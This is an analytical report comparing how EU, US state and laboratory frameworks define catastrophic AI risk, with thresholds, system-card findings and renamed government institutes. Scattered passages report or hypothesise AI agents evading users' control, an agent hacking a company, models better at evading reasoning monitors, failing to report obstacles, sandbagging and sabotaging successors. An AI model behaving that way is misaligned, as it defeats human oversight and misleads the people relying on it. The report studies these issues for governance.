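The earlier Californian draft covered harm to more than 100 people from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The California State Assembly's committee analysis also records the 100-person threshold. Before the bill passed, legislators lowered that threshold and removed "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered slow harm. A lawyer could still argue that two years of evasion is one long incident, but the deletion makes that harder. Legislators often narrow a definition so that companies can tell when it applies, so the deletion does not show that anyone found slow harm too difficult to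 measure.

SB 53's reporting rules would cover some versions of the scenario. If the loss of control injured even one person, it would be a "critical safety incident" that Tarnside had to report within 15 days. The same rule would apply if the model deceived Tarnside to get around its monitoring, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The scenario as described meets neither condition, because nobody was hurt and the agents evaded their users, not necessarily Tarnside.

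Under the Code, Tarnside would have to assess loss of control, but it would choose the scenarios. It could study a sudden escape from its own servers and leave out a slow loss of control at its customers' offices. Both scenarios involve getting around restrictions, so the short tests would be much the same, and the main difference would be in monitoring. To notice the slow version, Tarnside would need months of records on how often managers overrule the agents and how often the agents comply. A developer that thinks only in terms of single incidents has less reason to collect those records.

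### When the standards leave out catastrophe

In both states, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. New York requires the description to be "in detail". Tarnside could probably satisfy this requirement by reporting that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows NIST's risk framework, although neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework requires testing whether a model can help users with pathogens.

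It would not satisfy the separate duty to describe thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The framework must therefore still address catastrophe, but the gap in the standards leaves the developer to set the thresholds. "Industry-consensus best practices" are only a limited outside check on the developer, because the companies that form the consensus are largely the ones the laws regulate. Illinois's auditors will also lack outside criteria.

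California also ties some of its definitions to standards. Starting by 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and look for definitions that outsiders can verify. The review does not cover "catastrophic risk", so a future ISO/IEC definition of that term that included gradual harm would not, by itself, lead the department to reconsider the words "single incident" in California's definition.

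Signatories of the EU Code may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. If a standard doesn't mention loss of control, the Code's commitments on loss of control still apply. A weak standard could do more damage than no standard, because a provider might, for example, rely on its inadequate test for cyber offence instead of using a better test. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. The chairs hope their chapter will be a starting point for global standards. If it is, the list of four risks would move from a policy document into those standards.

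### The proposal for two triggers

Vanschoren's study addresses the earlier decision of which models should count as posing systemic risk. The JRC published it as outside advice, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Vanschoren argues that general ability is an incomplete guide to danger, since a model could do poorly on broad tests of reasoning and still be good at helping with cyberattacks. He therefore proposes a "dual trigger" based on both a model's general capabilities and its harmful propensities, as measured by safety benchmarks.

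To limit the cost, he recommends two tiers of testing. All general-purpose models would take a set of cheap capability tests, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a threshold, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to more expensive tests for specific risks, such as help with biological weapons. A group of experts would set the threshold.

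The tiers partly undermine the case for the second trigger. A model with modest general abilities and unusual skill in biology could pass the first tier, because the quick checks don't cover biology, and never reach the test that would detect the danger. The exception for sensitive uses helps only if the model's developer announces such a use. The first tier also depends on checks for manipulation and loss of control, the two areas where Vanschoren considers testing least mature. Adding a short biology test to the first tier would fix some of these problems with little extra work.

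The Act's definition of systemic risk is another obstacle. It refers to capabilities at the frontier, so a weaker model with a dangerous speciality fits the definition poorly. The Commission might be able to cover such a model through its power to designate models with equivalent capabilities or impact. But the chairs of the drafting group wanted the duties to apply to fewer models, and a second trigger could extend them to more.

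### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

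The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office's powers under the Act escalate, so it can evaluate a model itself if the information it receives is insufficient. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers, and reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

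The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A unit of 36 can read companies' reports, but it would struggle to repeat many of the evaluations in them.

Days before the powers took effect, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. Because the Code and SB 53 define incidents differently, a break-in of this kind could require a report in the EU but not in California. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that its model was involved. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured nobody and caused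 less than $1 billion in damage would not be a critical safety incident unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

### Too speculative, too few, or too hard to test

Some object that these risks are too speculative to name. No AI model has caused a pandemic, and money spent preparing for one could instead be spent on preventing fraud or discrimination, which already have victims. The Code addresses this objection with the precautionary principle, which holds that missing data is not a reason to ignore a severe risk. The objection is also weaker for two of the four risks now that models have broken into real companies' systems without anyone asking them to. It is still a fair objection to precise claims about how likely a catastrophe is.

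Other critics can argue that the list is too short. The Code lists concentration of power only as an example of a risk to consider, so a provider can consider it only briefly. Vanschoren notes that the Code puts more emphasis on security and misuse than most earlier safety research did, and less on issues such as bias. The state laws are narrower still and have no category for mass manipulation. A longer mandatory list would leave evaluators less time for each risk, but power concentration seems a strong candidate for a fifth entry because it could be as hard to reverse as loss of control.

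The most serious objection is about testing. Naming a risk obliges a company to look for it but doesn't give it a valid way to do so. Vanschoren's example for loss of control is the "time horizon" developed by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. It indicates how much an agent could do without supervision, but an agent that can work alone for a week may still stop when told to. One of his examples for manipulation is a test in which an AI tries to persuade another AI to hand over money, and success at that may reveal little about whether it could persuade voters. CSET cites a report that found that fewer than half of the companies reviewed described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, and that even those tests appeared to lack validity.

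A poor test can be worse than none if a company treats a low score as proof of safety. The Code reduces this danger by requiring providers to set a safety margin that allows for weak evaluations and to tell the AI Office how they ran and scored their tests. Its list of named risks also gives companies a reason to pay for better methods. Without the list, a provider that found loss of control hard to test could have left it out.

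It is harder to show that the definitions caused the tests. California's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and the Code took existing international approaches into account in its choice of four risks. Tests for biological and cyber capabilities might well have continued without the Code or California's law. An effect of the Code would be easier to see in tests for harmful manipulation, which were at an early stage when the Code made them compulsory for signatories and which the US state laws do not require.

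## Safety as laboratories define it in their own frameworks

California's legislature could point to existing frameworks because the leading laboratories had been writing them since 2023. METR proposed the idea that year, and Anthropic adopted the first framework in September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such frameworks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The companies' definitions for weapons and cyberattacks therefore mostly came before the legal ones.

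The laboratories use the word "safety" loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, has a chapter called "Model Safety" on how the model answers difficult prompts, including those from users under 18. The card covers attempts to get around the model's refusals under "Robustness", the model's own conduct under "Alignment", and abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe in a chapter called "Preparedness".

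### How severe a harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. The AI Act also uses the phrase "high-impact capabilities".

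A model that could give someone expert-level help in poisoning 500 people with a chemical weapon would pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the harm would fall short of OpenAI's "thousands" and would not destabilise global systems. This difference might not matter to testers, because a model that can help poison 500 people can probably help poison 5,000. It would matter to the company's lawyers, and the companies have responded by writing separate documents. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in its policy and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code.

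### Categories and capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes in words what a model must be able to do before the company has to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two for each category, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without a human. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

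Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, which are capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without added safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who work there, describe early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. If a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before launch.

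| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Categories | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research combined with misalignment |
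| How the company decides | Argument from all the evidence | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment |
| Main change in the current version | Revised threshold for automated research | Five criteria for tracking a risk; persuasion dropped | New type of capability level; two risk domains merged |

None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about cyberattacks, but the company tests for them anyway. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of Anthropic's latest system card, lists a chapter on cyber separate from the one on the policy's thresholds. The results also affect who can use its models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply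 for access to Mythos, whose safeguards are looser.

A laboratory may test heavily for a danger that its framework does not list. The listing mainly determines what the laboratory has promised to do about the test results.

### Measurability as a condition

OpenAI's rule for choosing categories fits the hypothesis better than any clause in the formal standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Dangers that might be severe but do not yet qualify go into "Research Categories", where OpenAI works on threat models and tests. These include a model's ability to replicate itself, to underperform deliberately in tests and to undermine safeguards, all of which bear on loss of control.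 Because OpenAI tracks only what it can measure, its firmest commitments apply to measurable dangers.

OpenAI applied the new criteria to persuasion in the same revision. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. The first version of the framework rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its "specific definition of severe harms". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

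This case clearly shows a definition removing a category, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about measurement, because OpenAI cited the kind of harm, not a lack of tests. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. The two companies had much the same measurement science available, so it cannot explain why they decided differently.

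Anthropic's framework has no threshold for manipulation either, but the company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a manipulation test with an inconclusive result. Anthropic plausibly ran the test because the EU Code obliges signatories to assess that risk. If so, this is a small example of an outside definition leading a company to test for something hard to measure.

### From fixed tests to arguments

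Anthropic's framework has moved away from measurement since 2023. The first version relied on tests chosen in advance, with a safety buffer. The tests were meant to catch a dangerous ability while the model was still a factor of six below the level of concern in "effective compute", a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both the preset tests and the buffer. The new version required it to make the case, using the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough from each threshold.

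Anthropic gave practical reasons. Tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. Testing every three months had also led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed some lapses from its first year, including tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

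These changes are the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Anthropic found that fixed, repeatable tests measured catastrophic risk badly, so it gave up those tests and kept trying to assess the risk. This leaves outsiders with less to check, because whether a company ran a named test it had promised to run is a matter of fact, while whether it has made a "strong argument" for safety is partly a matter of opinion. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

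The February 2026 rewrite also loosened the commitments tied to thresholds. GovAI notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic (2026) presented new public risk reports and safety roadmaps as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

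The other two companies also leave most of the judgement to themselves. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the safeguards sections generally set no level of assurance, so the framework does not commit OpenAI to much, but praised the new version for covering misaligned models inside the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, considers the April 2026 update an improvement, especially the additional capability levels and stricter security standard. But it calls the new governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

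### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could plausibly be responsible for doubling the rate of AI progress.

Doubling the rate means achieving two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so one year at double the rate would do the same. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the effort seldom produces twice the progress.

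In July 2026 Anthropic further clarified the baseline by addressing the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown in research. Suppose research has become harder, so that progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its former rate, and AI tools have doubled it back to that rate. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI tools. It argues that a steady trend may well continue, and that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration.

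The wording of Anthropic's research threshold affects a current decision. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects. He reports METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Under the July wording, even a factor of 3 may not be enough, because progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed significantly.

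If a model is over this threshold, it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an external review of its risk report whenever the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The wording of the threshold therefore affects whether anyone outside the company has to examine the evidence. Anthropic's reading is defensible, since a constant trend is less alarming than an accelerating one, but an outsider might reasonably want a review before the acceleration shows in the overall trend.

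### A biological threshold in the Mythos 5.2 card

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for new chemical and biological weapons shows how a laboratory uses a definition to make a decision. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic specifies most of the terms. The weapon must be able to cause consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The attackers would be a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Only a few hundred people in the world would have the expertise the model replaces. The baseline is what such a team could do with the best AI models of 2023.

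No laboratory can test this directly without developing a weapon. In the exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored the reports. The results point in different directions:

| Finding | What it suggests about CB-2 |
|---|---|
| No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Well short |
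| The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited loosely relevant papers | Short |
| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Closer than before |
| 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | Large time savings |

Sixteen hours is about two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work roughly seven times faster. But the graders and participants gave opinions on what would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without it. Teams also had operational problems with the software around the model, so attackers with better software might get more out of it.

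Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The feasibility scores support this, since saving time on a plan that would not work does not come close to replacing a world-class specialist. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody knows what higher score would have reversed the decision. Unlike a provider under the European drafts, Anthropic has fixed the definition in advance but not the score that would satisfy it, so it can weigh new evidence but can also explain away an unwelcome result.

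### Abilities, safeguards and conduct in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how the model behaves. Readers need all three because a very capable model with good safeguards can still mislead its users.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, received the first Critical rating. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model had Critical ability. Experts then found that it could discover unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and write working attacks on them, as InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is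 the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports. One way for a model to qualify as Critical is to produce such attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems. OpenAI applied that vague word cautiously by issuing its warning before it had a long list of examples.

Some of the biology tests are still exploratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have seen the answers. With so few results, a model that judged 15 correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 86%. In another test, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. This is close to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about a model working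 without a human.

Testing safeguards requires different versions of the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested one version without safeguards, one with only the model's own trained refusals, and others with full protection. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability, but it did find a weakness in the trained refusals. With the separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused a benchmark's requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The fully protected versions had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

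SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It had 15 weekdays, fewer than the 20 business days the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. Its preliminary report came after only four days and led to a change in the model, so a short test can be useful, although it is less likely to find subtle problems.

Assessments of conduct test what a model does without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has set no High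 or Critical level for this result because its framework lists undermining safeguards only as a Research Category. Models can still be tested for it, but the results have much weaker consequences under the framework than biology results do.

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, so test results may not predict how they behave in actual use.

### Rights, bias and the internal use of models

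A model that ranks job applicants and systematically puts women last would cross none of these companies' thresholds. Under the European risk management draft, this would count as interference with a fundamental right, and the provider would have to assess the risk. The frameworks also have no thresholds for loss of privacy, wrong medical advice or an accident that kills ten people. Anthropic acknowledges that catastrophic risks are not the only ones that matter and deals with others through its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's cards include tests of health advice and false statements, but those tests have no High or Critical level.

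The European drafts for high-risk systems also omit risks that laboratories' frameworks cover. They set no threshold for help with new weapons or for the automation of AI research. They concern systems that a provider puts on the market, so a certificate for the finished product would come too late to prevent harm that a model does before release. Anthropic's policy also covers models that only its own staff use, because a model could sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety before any customer sees it.

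In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, in which Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the third draft of the EU Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. They quoted passages relevant to each measure, and for most measures they found such passages from at least five companies. They did not assess whether any company would comply, and the quotations show only what companies have written about their practices. Still, the mapping is good evidence that the Code largely built on existing practice.

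Much of the mapping is now out of date. The final Code replaced the third draft that same month, Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and Google DeepMind has published two new versions of its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI also have compliance documents, so a new mapping would have to compare each company's legal commitments with its voluntary ones, which may differ.

### The objection from safety engineering

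Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI developers use the word "safety" without the discipline that goes with it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she distinguishes a system's safety from its alignment with human intentions. In safety engineering, a claim of safety rests on a hazard analysis for a particular setting, as in the European risk management draft. Khlaaf therefore wants developers to specify the conditions in which a system will operate before making claims about its safety.

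In the waterworks example, a capability test can show that the model knows a lot about chlorine, but not whether the pump is large enough to deliver a dangerous dose or whether the shut-off valve works. A weak model controlling a large pump could therefore poison a city, while a model that OpenAI rates High could run a small pump harmlessly.

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West also object on political grounds in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Societies took decades to develop accepted limits for the risk from nuclear plants. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced established methods and terms with ambiguous ones and taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. The frameworks partly support this. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and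 the people who would suffer in a pandemic have no part in it.

Hazard analysis is possible for at least some language models. In 2022 Khlaaf and several OpenAI researchers, including Pamela Mishkin, published a hazard analysis framework for models that write code, based on the company's work on Codex. The framework covers ways such a model could cause harm in use, from insecure code to effects on the labour market.

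Part of the laboratories' case for starting with capabilities is the Frontier Model Forum's argument to NIST that general-purpose models have no narrow set of uses to analyse. A model also keeps its capabilities wherever it is used. Thieves who copy a model that can design a pathogen can use it outside the operating conditions in the developer's hazard analysis. If the model cannot design a pathogen in any setting, the developer can rule out that danger without analysing each setting. A company can also use a threshold to detect danger before it has sold the model to anyone, when there are no accidents to learn from.

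These are good reasons for testing capabilities first, but as models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are harmless because they lack the skill to do damage. OpenAI can no longer make that argument for cybersecurity once it has rated a model Critical. It then has to show that filters work, that monitors detect misuse and that the model follows its instructions, all of which depends on who uses the model and what it can access. Anthropic already takes this approach to sabotage. In its policy, it describes how a model could do damage inside an AI company and expects access restrictions, code review and monitoring. Khlaaf's colleagues in the nuclear industry would recognise that as the beginning of a hazard analysis, but they would also ask who had approved the remaining risk.

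## Dropping the word safety: government institutes and their renamed programmes

In late 2023, governments began founding public institutes to test AI models, and they put "safety" in most of the names. Since February 2025, Britain, the United States and the international network that links the institutes have dropped the word. The institutes have no power to approve a model's remaining risk, as a government regulator does for a nuclear plant, but their choice of tests carries some official weight.

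| Old name | New name | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Focus on serious risks with security implications |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 | Long-term priorities and the pace of AI development |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Innovation, and an end to limits on developers |
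| CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By October 2026 | Probably the federal order on terminology |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium (NIST) | NIST AI Consortium | May 2026 | Expanded goals, including innovation and adoption |

Officials who rename an institute or programme usually change its priorities at the same time, so a later change in its work doesn't show that the new name caused it. Work that stays the same is better evidence of the name's effect, because it shows that testers can carry on without the word "safety".

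### Britain's change from safety to security

The British government renamed its institute on 14 February 2025 but kept the initials AISI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted the institute to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's published work covered more risks after it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, although "security" is the narrower word if it implies an attacker. Read literally, it might exclude an agent that disables its own monitoring to finish a task, since nobody is attacking anything. The institute's results for five language models in May 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, and safeguards. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 kept those subjects and also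 covered loss of control, including whether models can copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund for alignment research.

Some of the work did change to match the new name. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The May 2024 results had not covered bias, so excluding it removed nothing from those tests. The British case suggests that a narrower word need not narrow the testing when the staff and their interests stay much the same.

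### A safety network becomes a measurement network

The international network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025. AISI describes the network's new focus as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that Britain became the network's coordinator, and attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither reason explains why the network dropped the word "safety".

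The network was already measuring fairly ordinary properties under its old name. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, members tested a language model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. A later exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking, which are closer to serious misuse.

Under its new name, the network first published a list of key practices and open questions on automated evaluation, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It then completed its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, whom the network expects businesses and governments to need when they decide how to adopt AI. It covers automatically graded evaluations,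 mostly tests of capability.

The list of what it leaves out includes most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk:

- attacks on a model's safeguards
- tests of agents on long tasks
- assessments that require specialist expertise
- tests of propensity
- uplift studies

It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

This looks like an example of the hypothesis, and the network itself describes the mechanism. It warns that deciding to automate can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable" and lead evaluators to measure a stand-in for what they care about. It tells them to treat automation as a deliberate choice and to check a sample of automatic grades against human judgement.

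A test that follows the network's rule of thumb for dividing up questions is unlikely to catch rare failures. The rule is that evaluators use a few questions to explore, 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score, so that they don't tune the test to the questions they report. With 200 questions, they might explore with 5, tune with 145 and report on 50. If the model fails dangerously once in 1,000 questions, a run of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including such a failure. The network notes that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages, and recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

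The network says it started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. It refers readers to other sources for the methods it left out, such as METR for agents and the research organisation RAND for uplift studies, and says it may cover those methods later. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention in the next round. NIST also began with automated benchmarks, and a preference for mature methods explains this order at least as well as the network's new name does.

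The document could still narrow testing if others rely on it too heavily. Illinois will require auditors of frontier developers to follow "best practices", and a document with that title from a network of ten members is an obvious one to cite. An auditor who followed only this document could score a model carefully without ever testing whether it tends to evade control.

Not every member dropped "safety" from its name, and the names are a poor guide to what each institute wrote about. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute wrote papers for the same programme. Singapore's paper is about how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it, and Canada's is about how much evaluators should publish, given that data on weapons or hacking could help attackers. France's institute, which has "evaluation" and "security" in its name,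 wrote about what to test first when money and time are short.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

The American institute, which is part of NIST, changed more. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". But Lutnick's department still told the renamed institute to evaluate risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and also told it to assess foreign AI systems, which was a new task.

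In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, for abilities in biology, hacking and software development. In September 2025 the renamed centre published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, covering performance, cost, security and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. The last of these had far more to do with national competition than with catastrophe. It is also hard to measure, so the decision to test it reflects the administration's politics more than a preference for simple tests.

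The institutes kept working on testing methods. The network cites a NIST paper on agents that cheat in evaluations and a joint paper by the British and American institutes on analysing test logs. Keller and colleagues, writing for the centre under its CAISI name, describe NIST's aim as better measurement of performance, reliability and security for the companies and consumers who rely on it. In July 2026 NIST also launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

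The centre has since made less of its work public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff who reported to the White House. Sixteen days later, NIST published the centre's draft on measuring uplift and invited comments. This is consistent with the ABC report, because the draft describes a method and not test results. The centre may be testing the most dangerous abilities more than ever and sending the findings to the White House, or it may be testing them less. Outsiders can't tell which, and the wording of the centre's name isn't evidence either way.

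### The consortium's six task groups

NIST set up its consortium to bring companies, universities and other organisations into the work on AI measurement. Its original purpose was to support "safe and trustworthy AI", according to The National. The consortium launched in 2024 with about 200 partners and later grew to more than 280.

On 29 May 2026 NIST took "Safety Institute" out of the consortium's name and said the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. It presented the change as a step toward carrying out its own technology strategy and the White House's AI Action Plan. There are now six task groups:

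- **TEVV Zero Draft** works on NIST's draft testing standard.
- **Annotation for AI Risks and Validity** supports a tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** looks for gaps and open questions in evaluation science.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations**, run with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, bad reasoning and attacks on models.
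- **AI Documentation Cards** writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and Biological Security** shares ways of measuring and evaluating AI in those fields.

The last group existed under the old name, and NIST is restarting it. The consortium therefore dropped the word "safety" and revived its work on mass-casualty weapons in the same announcement. However, the group's stated task is only to share insights, not to run tests.

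The group on bias and misinformation also suggests that official wording doesn't control the work. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, yet NIST's consortium plans to explore solutions to misinformation. The subject seems to have survived because intelligence analysts need reliable language models.

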